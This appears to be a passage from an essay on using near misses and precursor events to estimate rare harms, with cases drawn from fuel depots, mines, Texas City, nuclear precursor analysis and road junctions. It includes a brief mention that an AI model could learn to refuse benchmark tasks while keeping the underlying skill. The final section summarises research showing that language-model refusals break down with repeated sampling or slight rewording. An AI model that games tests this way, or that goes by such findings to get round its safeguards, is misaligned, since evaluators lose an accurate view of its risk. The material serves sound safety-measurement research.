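| On a path most harm must take | Partly. It misses fires that start without a leak. | Partly. Growing tumours kill, but so can side effects. | Partly. It covers the model's skill, but not the attacker's intentions or the target's defences. |
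| Frequent enough | Yes. The company has 1,200 leaks a year. | Yes. Scans give a result for most patients within months. | Yes. Testers can run it as often as they like. |
| Hard to move without moving the harm | No. Managers can leave leaks out of the records. | Often not. A drug can shrink tumours without extending life. | No. A model can learn to refuse the test tasks and keep the underlying skill. |
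| Independently measurable | Yes, if outside inspectors visit unannounced. | Yes, if the people reading the scans don't know who got which treatment. | Yes, if outside testers have full access and keep the tasks secret. |

All three do well on frequency and badly on the third criterion. Buyse and colleagues give direct evidence of this for tumour shrinkage, reporting that it failed as a surrogate for survival in most of the advanced solid cancers analysed. Independent measurement helps when leaks go unrecorded, but not when a drug actually shrinks tumours without extending life.

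Measuring closer to the harm can improve an indicator. The depot company could count only vapour clouds instead of drips. Vapour clouds are harder to hide because they set off gas alarms, but they are also far less common.

### Closer indicators are stronger but slower

Suppose that all the company's serious fires begin with a leak, and that it has 22 vapour clouds and one small fire a year. The last column of the table below shows how long the company would need to notice that an event had become twice as common. It assumes the company waits long enough to expect 10 events at the usual rate, and raises the alarm if it sees 16 or more. This gives a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 84% chance of detecting a doubling.

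| Event | Usual number | Chance that it leads to a serious fire | Time to notice a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 1,200 a year | 1 in 11,000 | 3 days |
| Vapour cloud | 22 a year | 1 in 200 | 5 to 6 months |
| Small fire | 1 a year | 1 in 9 | 10 years |
| Serious fire | 1 every 9 years | Certain | 90 years |

The leak count changes by far the soonest, but it may double only because a bad batch of seals is dripping harmlessly. It also doesn't reflect failures later on the path. If electricians stop maintaining the spark-proof equipment, vapour clouds will ignite more often, even though leaks and clouds are no more common. Small fires will increase, but confirming the increase may take years.

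This is a reason to measure at more than one point. If the company counts both leaks and clouds, it can see when leaks become more likely to produce clouds, perhaps because staff are taking longer to shut the valves. Counts are too small to track the step from cloud to fire, but the company can inspect the spark-proof equipment instead.

Medical researchers face the same choice. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming note in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* that many factors affect how patients feel, function and survive, which dilutes the effect of any one treatment. Trials that measure these outcomes directly therefore have to be larger and usually longer.

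Two analyses that Buyse and colleagues compare suggest that a surrogate closer to the final harm can predict it better. For breast cancer patients who have drug treatment before surgery, doctors learn within months whether the tumour has disappeared. But differences between treatments on this measure explained only about 3% of the variation in their effects on relapse and death. The other analysis covered eight trials in HER2-positive breast cancer, a type with too much of a growth-promoting protein, and used a later measure, the time until a patient relapses or dies. Treatments' effects on this measure explained 85% of the variation in their effects on survival. It took about 6 years for 20% of these patients to relapse or die, and about 13 years for 20% to die, so the surrogate could roughly halve the wait.

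The two analyses involve different patients and outcomes, so distance from death may not explain the whole gap. The later measure also counts deaths as well as relapses, so part of its stronger link is true by definition.

For an AI model, a hacking benchmark is at the start of the path to harm, and it has the great advantage that developers can run it before release. Attempts to misuse the model are closer to the harm, but they begin only once people have access to it, and developers won't catch them all. Chin points out that society can also reduce the risk further along the path, by strengthening cyber defences or limiting the damage from attacks. If hospitals and power companies do this, the model becomes less dangerous, but its benchmark score stays the same.

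## Deciding which near misses to count

If the fuel-depot company uses near misses as one of its indicators, its head of safety has to define what counts as one. Staff could report anything from a dripping valve to a pump fire, and according to a popular old theory, companies should collect as many reports as they can.

### Heinrich's triangle

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, concluded in 1931 that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers draw these numbers as a triangle, with the major injury at the top. In the 1960s Frank Bird, who also worked in insurance, proposed a version with four layers: 1 serious injury, 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents that damaged property and 600 near misses.

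People often merge two claims about the triangle. One is that the ratios are stable, so a company could use its number of near misses to estimate how many major injuries to expect. The other is that minor and major accidents share causes, so preventing minor ones also prevents major ones.

Two kinds of incident can occur in a steady ratio without sharing a cause. A depot company might have 500 cut hands for every serious fire, year after year, because both become more common when there is more work. Gloves would prevent the cuts but not the fires. Incidents can also share a cause without occurring in a steady ratio. Leaks and fires might both result from worn seals, while the number of leaks per fire could vary widely between depots because some have more sources of sparks.

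### Testing the ratios

Nobody can check the figures behind Heinrich's safety triangle because his original data are no longer available (Yorio and Moore, 2018, *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*). Later data show how much the triangle's shape depends on what people have to report. For every death between 2006 and 2017, US mines reported about 2 permanently disabling injuries, 129 injuries that led to lost or restricted working days, 63 lesser injuries and 29 near misses (Yorio, Haas and colleagues, 2020, *Lagging or leading?*). There are fewer reported near misses than injuries because the law requires mines to report only certain serious kinds, such as roof falls, explosions and hoist failures. The near-miss count would be far higher if mines had to report every stumble.

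Whether more severe incidents are stronger warnings of a death can also depend on how severity is defined. Yorio and Moore studied 27,446 mines between 2000 and 2012 to see whether more severe incidents in one year were stronger warnings of a death in the next. Under the regulator's own categories, this was only partly true, since an injury with no lost working days was a slightly stronger warning than one with lost days. When they grouped mines by the total number of days lost, the expected order appeared. They concluded that there was no fixed ratio between incidents of different severity.

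*Heinrich's pyramid and occupational safety* (2018) is more favorable to Heinrich. It uses data from more than 50,000 companies in Chile over 28 months to test whether the pyramid's proportions stay the same when the accident rate falls. They change, but so little that the paper concludes the pyramid is valid for practical purposes. The pyramid may be accurate enough to forecast injuries across a whole economy, but it doesn't show a company which injuries to prevent.

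### Testing shared causes

A more direct test compares the causes of accidents at each level of severity. *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) lists the ten most common causes at each level for US mines between 2000 and 2012. The table shows some of them. Powered haulage means trucks, conveyors and other machines that move material.

| Cause | Share of deaths | Share of injuries with lost or restricted days | Share of near misses |
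|---|---|---|---|
| Powered haulage | 29% | 10% | 0.4% |
| Machinery | 19% | 11% | Not in top ten |
| Slips and falls | 10% | 25% | Not in top ten |
| Roof falls | 9% | 3% | 73% |
| Handling material | Not in top ten | 34% | Not in top ten |

Machinery and falls injure many miners and kill some. But handling material is the largest cause of injuries and is not among the ten largest causes of death, so a mine could cut its injury rate by a third with better lifting equipment and leave the risk of death almost unchanged. Powered haulage kills more miners than anything else, yet it hardly appears in the near-miss count, because mines don't have to report a truck that narrowly misses someone.

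Other evidence is mixed. Yorio and Moore cite a study of British railways that found consistent causes at different levels of severity, and other studies that found distinct causes. The most useful result may be Bellamy's, from 23,000 serious incidents (summarised by Yorio and colleagues). She concluded in 2015 that frequent minor incidents can reveal the causes of severe ones, but only within the same type of hazard. The depot company may therefore learn something about large fuel leaks from small ones, but probably not from cut hands.

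Yorio and colleagues cite a finding that US states with lower rates of non-fatal injury tended to have higher death rates. Under-reporting may explain some of this, because an injury is much easier to hide than a death.

### What near misses predicted in mines

Yorio and colleagues directly tested whether injuries and near misses predict deaths, using records from 24,910 mines between 2006 and 2017. For each mine and year, they compared whether anyone had died with the number of injuries and near misses at the same mine in the previous year. They counted a disaster as one fatal event however many people it killed, so that the 29 deaths at the Upper Big Branch mine in 2010 would not distort the results. That left 413 fatal events. They also adjusted for hours worked, because larger mines tend to have more injuries, near misses and deaths.

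They report odds ratios, so a value of 1.03 for near misses means that each additional near miss multiplies the odds of a fatal event in the following year by 1.03. The table also shows results from Yorio and Moore's earlier study, which covered some of the same mines and years.

| One more of these in the previous year | Odds ratio, 2000–2012 | Odds ratio, 2006–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1.37 | 1.13 (not significant) |
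| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.01 (not significant) | 1.02 |
| Lesser reportable injury | 1.01 (not significant) | 1.04 |
| Near miss | 1.02 | 1.03 |

Only near misses predicted deaths in both studies. The kinds of injury that predicted deaths in one study did not in the other, perhaps partly because the earlier study put all four kinds of incident into one model and the later one tested each separately.

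The effect of each near miss is small. The averages in the later study imply that a mine had about a 0.23% chance of a fatal event in a given year, and ten more near misses would raise that chance to about 0.31%. Hours worked was a stronger predictor than any kind of incident.

Near misses may have predicted deaths partly because they were more common in underground mines, which everyone already knew to be dangerous. Yorio and Moore report that about 75% of the near misses were falls of rock from a mine's roof or working face, which could easily have killed someone. Nearly half of the mines in both studies dig sand and gravel, mostly from open pits with no roof to fall, and neither study's main models adjusted for the type of mine. The results therefore don't settle whether a rise in near misses at one mine means that the mine has become more dangerous, which is what a manager wants to know.

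Mines also reported 67% more near misses in the year after a fatal event. Conditions may have worsened, but Yorio and colleagues think it more likely that people became more willing to report after a death. A count of near misses depends on both how many occur and how willing people are to report them.

### How much of an injury rate is chance

Many companies judge their safety by a broader count. In the United States, a recordable injury is one that requires more than first aid, or that leads to unconsciousness, time off, restricted work or a transfer to another job. The recordable rate is

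recordable injuries × 200,000 / hours worked

and 200,000 hours is roughly what 100 people work in a year. A cut that needs four stitches counts the same as a death. A falling girder that just misses someone doesn't count at all.

*The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) examined 15 years of monthly records from ten construction companies. It concluded that the total recordable incident rate (TRIR) was 96 to 98% random, meaning that the best model predicted the observed rate in only 2 to 4% of trials. Past rates had reasonable predictive power only when they covered at least 100 months.

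A company of 100 people whose true rate is one recordable injury per 100 workers a year has a 37% chance of a year with no injuries and a 26% chance of a year with two or more. Its managers might celebrate the first and order an inquiry after the second, although the underlying risk had not changed. If the company sees one injury in a year, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from 0.18 to 5.66. To narrow the interval to between 0.95 and 1.05, it would need about 300 million hours of work, or 150,000 people working for a year.

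The 96 to 98% figure is a good reason to ignore monthly and yearly changes in a company's injury rate, but a long-run average can still be useful. If a company's safety never changed, all the variation in its monthly rate would be random, but its average over many years would still be some guide to how often its workers get hurt.

Hallowell and colleagues also found no association between the recordable rate and deaths. They don't report how many deaths their data include, which weakens this evidence because it is hard to tell how strong a link had to be for them to detect it. They also say the data cover 3.26 trillion hours of work, but they probably meant billion, because trillion would mean that ten companies employed about 109 million people.

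The construction and mining results can both be right. A link as weak as the one in the mines takes thousands of sites to detect, and no single company could use it to tell whether a year with few injuries reflected safer work or luck. SHP's *Safety Metrics*, an article in a British trade magazine, calls the mining research strong evidence but still advises against tying managers' incentives to injury rates, because unreported and misclassified injuries make the rates unreliable.

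The problem also affects indicators that researchers have validated against the recordable rate. In *Predictive Validity of Safety Leading Indicators* (2016), Salas and Hallowell used data on 261 oil and gas contractors to build a model from measures taken to reduce risk. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with the contractors' actual recordable rates. That is hard to explain if the rate is almost entirely random, unless the differences between contractors are much more stable than one contractor's changes over time. Even if the model is sound, it predicts recordable injuries, so a contractor could take every measure in it without becoming less likely to have a fatal accident.

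### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a distillation tower. At 1:04 pm the tower held 158 feet of liquid, but the control system showed 7.9 feet. Liquid escaped through the relief valves into a drum, then through the drum's open stack into the air, where the vapour exploded. The explosion killed 15 people and injured more than 170.

The refinery's injury record had been excellent. In July 2004, the site told a senior BP executive that its recordable injury rate was its "best ever", according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated the explosion. On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the refinery's head told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far might also be the best ever. Senior managers had considered stepping in at Texas City but decided not to because injury rates had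 improved.

But leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. That increase is far too large to be chance, unlike most changes in an injury rate, though better reporting could explain some of it. A burst pipe caused a $30 million fire in March 2004, and accidents killed three workers that year. The refinery's business plan for 2005 warned that the site would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months. Workers told consultants that managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not enough about catastrophe.

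The most relevant near misses hardly entered the records. The drum and stack had been involved in eight earlier incidents. BP investigated only two of them as safety incidents, and three were not in any of its databases. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid in the tower rose above the range of its level gauge in more than three-quarters of startups, and in nearly half it stayed there for over an hour. Operators didn't report this, and managers didn't look at the computer records that showed it.

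The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), or Baker panel, found that BP had made the same mistake about injury rates across its five US refineries. It also thought staff were probably under-reporting incidents and near misses. Other companies used injury rates in this way too.

One explosion can't show that rising leak counts predict explosions in general, since investigators don't write similar reports about refineries where leaks rose and no explosion followed. But Texas City is enough to refute the idea that a good injury record makes an explosion unlikely. The tower startups are more specific evidence than the leaks because they involved early steps in the sequence that led to the deaths.

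### Counting by tier and by potential

In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published Recommended Practice 754, which has the same four tiers as the CCPS rules. Tier 1 covers larger releases and Tier 2 covers smaller ones. Tier 3 covers challenges to the safety systems, such as when a relief valve has to open or a process goes outside its safe limits. Tier 4 covers the condition of the barriers and how well people maintain them, including overdue inspections, out-of-date procedures and unfinished repairs.

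In the Texas City case, the explosion belongs in Tier 1 and the overfilled towers in Tier 3. Tier 4 would include the refinery's failure to complete the actions its own incident investigations had called for. By the end of 2004, it had completed only 33% of them.

Companies can compare themselves with others on Tiers 1 and 2, which have common definitions. Tiers 3 and 4 depend on a site's equipment, so they are mainly for the site's own use. A refinery with many automatic shutdowns may be safer than one with few, yet record more Tier 3 events.

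Another response is to count only events that could have killed someone, whether or not anyone was hurt. This would include a spanner that falls 20 metres and lands beside a worker, but not a sprained wrist. US mining law similarly requires reports of roof falls that hurt nobody. CSRA's *Alternatives to TRIR*, from the research group behind the study of construction companies, lists several replacements for the recordable rate, including one that involves checking whether crews have controls in place against high-energy hazards, such as heavy loads overhead.

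This approach removes the sprains and cuts that dominate injury rates, but someone has to judge what could have happened. Almost any event could have killed someone if enough other things had gone wrong, and a manager who wants a low count can nearly always find a reason why nothing serious was possible. The judgement also needs to be about a particular hazard, because a near-fatal fall from a tank roof is little guide to the risk of an explosion.

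### Leading and lagging indicators

Safety managers usually divide indicators into lagging and leading. Lagging indicators, such as injuries, record failures that have already happened. Leading indicators, such as overdue inspections, are supposed to warn of failures beforehand. Many people count near misses as leading because nobody has been hurt yet.

Travers, who helped write the British safety regulator's guidance on indicators, disagrees. In *Why a near-miss is never a leading indicator!* (2016), he argues that a near miss is the result of a barrier that has already failed. His example is a fuel tank with a gauge, a high-level alarm and an automatic cut-out. The filling system is meant to stop at a planned level below the alarm. If the fuel rises past that level, the system has failed even if the alarm never sounds, and next time the alarm and the cut-out might not work.

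Yorio and colleagues take a middle position, that near misses have properties of both leading and lagging indicators. They point out that even injuries, the standard lagging indicator, were associated with later deaths in mines. Much of this dispute disappears once someone specifies which event an indicator leads or lags. For example, an overfilled tank comes after the failure of the filling system and before any fire. Travers himself thinks people spend too much time on the labels and that the information matters more.

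The label can still affect what managers do. Managers who count near misses alongside safety talks and training sessions, as signs of a healthy safety programme, may be pleased to see many and investigate few. They have to find out which barrier failed and repair it if they treat each near miss as a failure. Travers worries that the term "near miss" makes it easy to dismiss an event as good luck, and would rather call it an adverse system outcome.

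His view also changes where the data come from. A company that defines a near miss as fuel above the planned level can count near misses automatically from its gauges, instead of relying on people's willingness to report them. At Texas City, this would have revealed years of overfilled towers. It might not have helped on the day of the explosion, when the gauge was wrong, so a company that counts this way also has to check its instruments.

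### Writing a counting rule

A definition is only one part of a near-miss programme. *Near-miss incident management in the chemical process industry* (Phimister and colleagues, 2003) divides these programmes into seven stages so that a site can find its weakest stage. The paper draws on more than 100 interviews at 20 chemical and pharmaceutical sites. But without a clear definition, two depots with identical events will report different numbers. The head of safety can write one as follows.

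1. Name one target harm. Here it is a serious fire. Falls and road accidents need their own counts.
2. List the events on the path to that harm that staff or instruments can observe, and give each a threshold. "A significant leak" invites argument, and "50 litres within an hour" doesn't.
3. Leave the actual outcome out of the rule. Whether someone was hurt, or someone noticed in time, should not decide whether an event counts.
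4. Put faults that staff find during inspections in a separate count. They show the condition of the barriers, and their number depends on how many inspections take place.
5. Choose a measure of exposure, such as the number of tank fillings. Otherwise the busiest depots will always look the most dangerous.
6. Ask two people to apply the draft separately to the same 50 old reports. Wherever they disagree, rewrite the rule.
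7. Estimate how many events it will produce. At 22 a year, the company would need more than four years to collect the 96 events that measure a rate to within 20%.

Suppose she arrives at this rule. A fire near miss is any unplanned event in which at least 50 litres of fuel escape within an hour, a gas detector correctly detects flammable vapour, a tank rises above its planned filling level, someone brings an unauthorised source of sparks into a fuel area, or a fire starts there but stays small. An event that meets several of these conditions counts once. The thresholds are invented, and a real company would set its own with its engineers. The table applies the rule to ten events.

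| Event | Fire near miss? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A driver cuts his hand on a toolbox and needs four stitches. | No | It is not on the path to a fire. |
| A valve drips a litre of fuel an hour into a tray. | No | It is below the threshold, but still belongs in the leak count. |
| A hose coupling fails and 400 litres of fuel escape. Nothing ignites. | Yes | The leak is above the threshold. |
| A gas alarm sounds, but the detector is faulty and there is no vapour. | No | The faulty detector goes in the count of barrier faults. |
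| A tank rises 10 centimetres above its planned level. An operator stops the pump before the alarm sounds. | Yes | The filling system failed, even though the operator noticed. |
| A tank reaches its alarm level and the automatic cut-out stops the pump. | Yes | The filling system failed. It counts once, though the alarm and the cut-out both operated. |
| A contractor uses a grinder beside a tank without permission. There is no vapour. | Yes | The sparks were there, and only the vapour was missing. |
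| An inspector finds a corroded earthing cable. | No | It is a barrier fault, and an urgent one, because lightning could start a fire. |
| A pump catches fire and staff put it out within two minutes. | Yes | The fire started and stayed small. |
| A worker falls four metres from a tank roof and needs only first aid. | No | It could have killed him, but not by fire, so it belongs in the count of falls. |

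Five of the ten are fire near misses. The recordable injury rate would include only the cut hand.

The corroded cable is the hardest case because it may be more dangerous than some of the events that count. Leaving it out of the near-miss total is safe only if someone also checks the count of barrier faults. The five near misses are not equally dangerous either, so the company shouldn't treat five overfilled tanks as equivalent to five pump fires.

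Once the rule is in use, the head of safety should avoid changing it. If she lowered the threshold for leaks from 50 litres to 20, the count would rise even if the depots were no more dangerous. If she has to change it, she can count near misses under both the old and new rules for a year, so the company can tell how much of any increase comes from the new definition.

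## Turning precursors into an estimate of harm

To estimate the rate of serious fires, the head of safety has to weight each near miss by its conditional harm probability, the chance that it would have ended in a serious fire. She can work this out from the safeguards that stood between the event and the fire. Or she can measure how close many mild events came to a serious fire and extend the pattern to severe ones.

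### Multiplying through the barriers

Suppose that an operator watching a tank fails to stop an overfill one time in 5, and that the automatic cut-out fails one time in 50. If both fail, fuel overflows and forms a vapour cloud, which leads to a serious fire one time in 200. An analyst treats whatever failed as having failed, and gives whatever worked its usual chance of failing. If the operator stopped the pump, the conditional harm probability is

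1/5 × 1/50 × 1/200 = 1/50,000

If the operator missed the overfill and the cut-out stopped the pump, it is

1/50 × 1/200 = 1/10,000

Each event counts as one near miss, but the one that got past the operator is five times as dangerous as the other. A small fire, which becomes serious one time in nine, is over 1,000 times as dangerous as either.

Engineers draw such calculations as an event tree, a diagram that splits at each safeguard into a branch where it works and a branch where it fails. They multiply the probabilities along each path, then add the results for the paths that end in harm.

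The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses precursors to estimate the risk of damage to a reactor's core. According to its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), an expert committee recommended such analysis in 1978, and the NRC set up the programme after the Three Mile Island accident the following year. If something disturbed the reactor, such as a loss of power from the grid, analysts take the disturbance as given and calculate the chance that core damage would have followed. If equipment was broken but nothing disturbed the reactor, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted.

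An event is a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, an important precursor at one in 10,000, and a significant precursor at one in 1,000. At some plants, the cut-off for counting a disturbance as a precursor is higher than one in a million. In March 2024, a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana had a conditional probability of 6 in a million, but it wasn't counted as a precursor because the cut-off there was 18 in a million.

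### The hole at Davis-Besse

The most recent significant precursor on the commission's 2024 list was discovered at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002. Workers repairing a cracked nozzle in the lid of the reactor vessel found a cavity beside it by chance. According to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, the cavity extended through 6.63 inches of carbon steel, down to a thin stainless steel liner. The liner had been holding in the reactor's full pressure, which it was not designed to do.

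Two more faults emerged that year. If the lid had burst, pumps would have had to send the escaped cooling water from a sump back to the core. But debris and unsuitable paint could have blocked the sump, and even a little debris could have wrecked the high-pressure pumps.

NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) calculates the chance of core damage over the year before the discovery. The path that contributed most had three steps:

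1. The lid fails and causes a large loss of cooling water (2.6%).
2. Debris blocks the sump (20%).
3. Operators can't restore the flow (80%).

0.026 × 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.0042

There was also a 1% chance that operators would fail to start recirculating the water, which raises the figure for large breaks to 0.0044. Other paths, mostly smaller breaks, add 0.0018, for a total of 0.0062. Subtracting the risk in a normal year, 0.00006, leaves about 0.0061, or 1 in 160.

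The three faults were far more dangerous together than apart, which a simple count of faults would not show. The damaged lid alone gave an estimate of about 6 in 10,000, using the commission's usual figures for everything else. The sump and pump faults gave only a few in a million each, because the plant would probably never have needed that equipment without a damaged lid.

The 1 in 160 figure is uncertain. The 2.6% depends partly on expert judgement about how fast the cavity grew, and other reasonable assumptions about the lid and the sump gave totals between 0.2% and 3%. Even the lowest total is above the cut-off for a significant precursor.

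### Adding up the events

The sum of the conditional probabilities is the expected number of accidents from those events. Dividing it by reactor-years, the total years of operation across all reactors, gives an accident rate. The table lists every significant precursor the commission has identified from 1986 onwards.

| Date | Plant | What happened | Chance of core damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1986 | Catawba 1 | A weld broke and the reactor lost coolant. | 0.003 |
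| December 1986 | Turkey Point 3 | Control rods did not insert automatically, and a relief valve stuck open. | 0.001 |
| April 1991 | Shearon Harris | Broken valves and pipes would have diverted emergency cooling water. | 0.006 |
| September 1994 | Wolf Creek | Operators accidentally drained 9,200 gallons of coolant. | 0.003 |
| February 1996 | Catawba 2 | The plant lost outside power, and backup power to one circuit took over two hours to connect. | 0.002 |
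| February 2002 | Davis-Besse | The lid corroded, and the sump and pumps were faulty. | 0.006 |
| Total | | | 0.021 |

The United States had roughly 100 reactors from 1986 to 2023, which amounts to about 3,800 reactor-years. The estimated rate is therefore 0.021 / 3,800, or one core-damage accident per 180,000 reactor-years. No such accident occurred in that period, and from that alone the rule of three gives only an upper bound of one per 1,300 reactor-years.

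The precursor estimate is so much lower because it draws on what engineers know about each barrier, and it is only as accurate as that knowledge. It also leaves out all the smaller precursors. Starting the table a year earlier would raise the total by about half, because it would then include an event in June 1985, when operators at Davis-Besse mistakenly cut off the emergency water supply to the steam generators. The commission rated that event at 1 in 100.

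According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), plants filed 165 event reports in 2024, and analysts examined 24 of them closely. They identified ten precursors that year, including one that no plant had described in an event report. They identified 74 from 2015 to 2024, the fewest for any ten years in the programme's history. Two of the 74, both losses of outside power, made up about 65% of the total risk.

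The commission found no significant upward trend and concluded that its oversight remained effective. The lack of a trend is weak evidence for this, because the total depends so heavily on two events that it could double or halve by luck. The record on emergency diesel generators is less reassuring, since their failures produced 16 precursors in three years, equal to the programme's highest count.

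### Objections to the method

Multiplying probabilities assumes that barriers fail independently, but a single cause can disable several at once. On a badly run shift at the fuel depot, the operator may be distracted and the cut-out may not have been tested. If, on such shifts, the cut-out fails one time in 5 instead of one in 50, an overfill that the operator misses is ten times as dangerous as in the earlier calculation.

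The commission's models include separate probabilities for shared failures. At Davis-Besse, a fan that cooled a pump room had a 1 in 500 chance of failing to keep running. If two such fans failed independently, both would fail 4 times in a million, but the model uses a probability of 160 in a million for a shared failure. Analysts also look for faults at the same plant that overlapped in time. They can miss some, because plants usually don't have to report the failure of one unit in a system that has a spare.

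An event tree also leaves out any accident that nobody thought of, and can badly underestimate the risk of one that nobody studied. NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* acknowledges that the commission had called the type of damage at Davis-Besse unforeseen. The models did include a sump blockage, but estimated its chance poorly. A 1975 federal study put it at one in a million, with little explanation, and later models used 5 in 100,000. Using the later figure would have made the result of the three-step calculation for Davis-Besse about 3,000 times lower. Correcting that figure accounts for part of the gap between the risk from the lid alone and the risk from all three faults.

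The commission replies that studying precursors improves the models. It has also widened them. In 2018 it added earthquakes to its analyses of faults, and in 2020 it added high winds, though as of 2024 most models still left out fires and floods inside the plant. These improvements are a good reason to keep the programme, but analysts make many of the corrections only after an event surprises them. The estimates are therefore most trustworthy for the kinds of accident that analysts already understand.

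Adding up precursors can also count the same risk more than once. The depot company can estimate about 0.11 serious fires a year from its leaks, its vapour clouds or its small fires. Each estimate covers the same serious fires, traced from a different stage, so adding all three would predict a fire every three years instead of every nine. The company can avoid this by counting events at only one stage.

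Nuclear precursors come from many different stages, so the commission relies on other rules. It subtracts the risk of a normal year. If two faults overlapped, it analyses the period of overlap separately from the periods when only one was present. If a disturbance coincided with faulty equipment, it takes the higher of the two results instead of adding them. These rules prevent the obvious errors, but the sum is still not an exact accident rate.

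### Extending the tail

An event tree needs barriers with known failure rates. At a road junction, the main barrier is often a driver who notices the other car in time, and nobody has a reliable failure rate for that. Road engineers can instead film the junction and measure how close cars come to colliding. These near-collisions are called traffic conflicts. One common measure is time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction, so a value of zero means a crash.

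Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values in a set of data. Hydrologists and financial analysts use it too. *Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (2023) describes two versions. In one, analysts divide the data into blocks, such as hours, and fit a curve to the most extreme value in each. In the other, they fit a curve to every value beyond a threshold. For a wide range of data, values beyond a high enough threshold roughly follow the generalised Pareto distribution:

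P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here y is the distance beyond the threshold, σ sets the scale, and ξ sets the shape of the tail. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), which falls by the same factor with each equal increase in y. If ξ is positive, extreme values are more common than this exponential formula predicts. If ξ is negative, values have an upper limit.

Suppose a junction has 200 conflicts a week with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds. A crash is then a conflict that goes 1.5 seconds beyond the threshold. If σ is 0.15 seconds, the predictions are:

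| Shape (ξ) | Chance that a conflict is a crash | Predicted crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 in 3,300 | 3 a year |
| 0 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 every 2 years |
| −0.05 | 1 in a million | 1 every 100 years |
| −0.1 | 0 | None, ever |

Four weeks of video would provide 800 conflicts, enough to estimate ξ to within about 0.07. The first three rows would all be consistent with the data.

Even so, the method improves on Heinrich's triangle in one respect. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) points out that the method estimates risk from how closely cars approach each other, without assuming a fixed ratio of conflicts to crashes. It also needs no crash records, so researchers can save them for checking its forecasts. In 2006, Songchitruksa and Tarko used the method to estimate right-angle crashes at urban junctions from the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it.

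*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) cites studies in which extreme value methods predicted crash numbers more accurately than regression models, but this doesn't show how far off a particular forecast might be. A useful validation has to pool many junctions or many years, because a few years of crashes at one junction give only a rough estimate of its long-run average. Three crashes in five years, for example, are consistent with an average of anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes per five years.

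The method may be more useful for comparing a junction before and after a change. *Using Extreme Value Theory to Evaluate the Leading Pedestrian Interval* (2023) applies it to near misses between vehicles and pedestrians at sites with and without traffic lights that give pedestrians a head start.

### Forecasting what a model will rarely say

AI developers face a similar problem, because they may test a model on a few thousand queries and then release it to users who send billions. Unlike road engineers, they can easily generate a much larger set of queries and use it to check a forecast.

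A model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query it refuses in testing may still produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance of a harmful answer on any one attempt the query's elicitation probability, p. Like time to collision, it measures how close a failure was even when nothing went wrong.

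They convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p). Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. In practice, this means that −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example:

| Number of queries | Exponent | Success rate of the riskiest query |
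|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1 in 60 |

In this invented example, the first two rows are measurements and the last two are forecasts. The exponent (the power of ten) shrinks by a third in each row.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured the chance that Anthropic models from 2024 would give a specific harmful answer to each query. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest chance among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000.

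The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. But most of the probabilities were tiny, so the forecasts were off by less than two percentage points on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest.

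In a smaller test that was closer to real misuse, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each contained a key piece of information. The average error was only a factor of 1.5. They also found that the overall risk can be high even if each query is unlikely to produce a harmful answer. If people send a million queries that each have a one in a million chance of doing so, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

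Sampling thousands of answers to every query takes a lot of computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs fewer samples. It alters a model's internal activity so that the model gives harmful answers more readily, then corrects for the alteration when counting those answers. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one-thousandth of a case. The method gave estimates similar to those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's internal workings and a second model that correctly judges which answers are harmful.

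Their results also show that a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries on the first attempt. After 10,000 attempts per query, it had answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. Another model, Phi-4, had about a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobia, but a 19% chance when Angell and colleagues reworded the question slightly.

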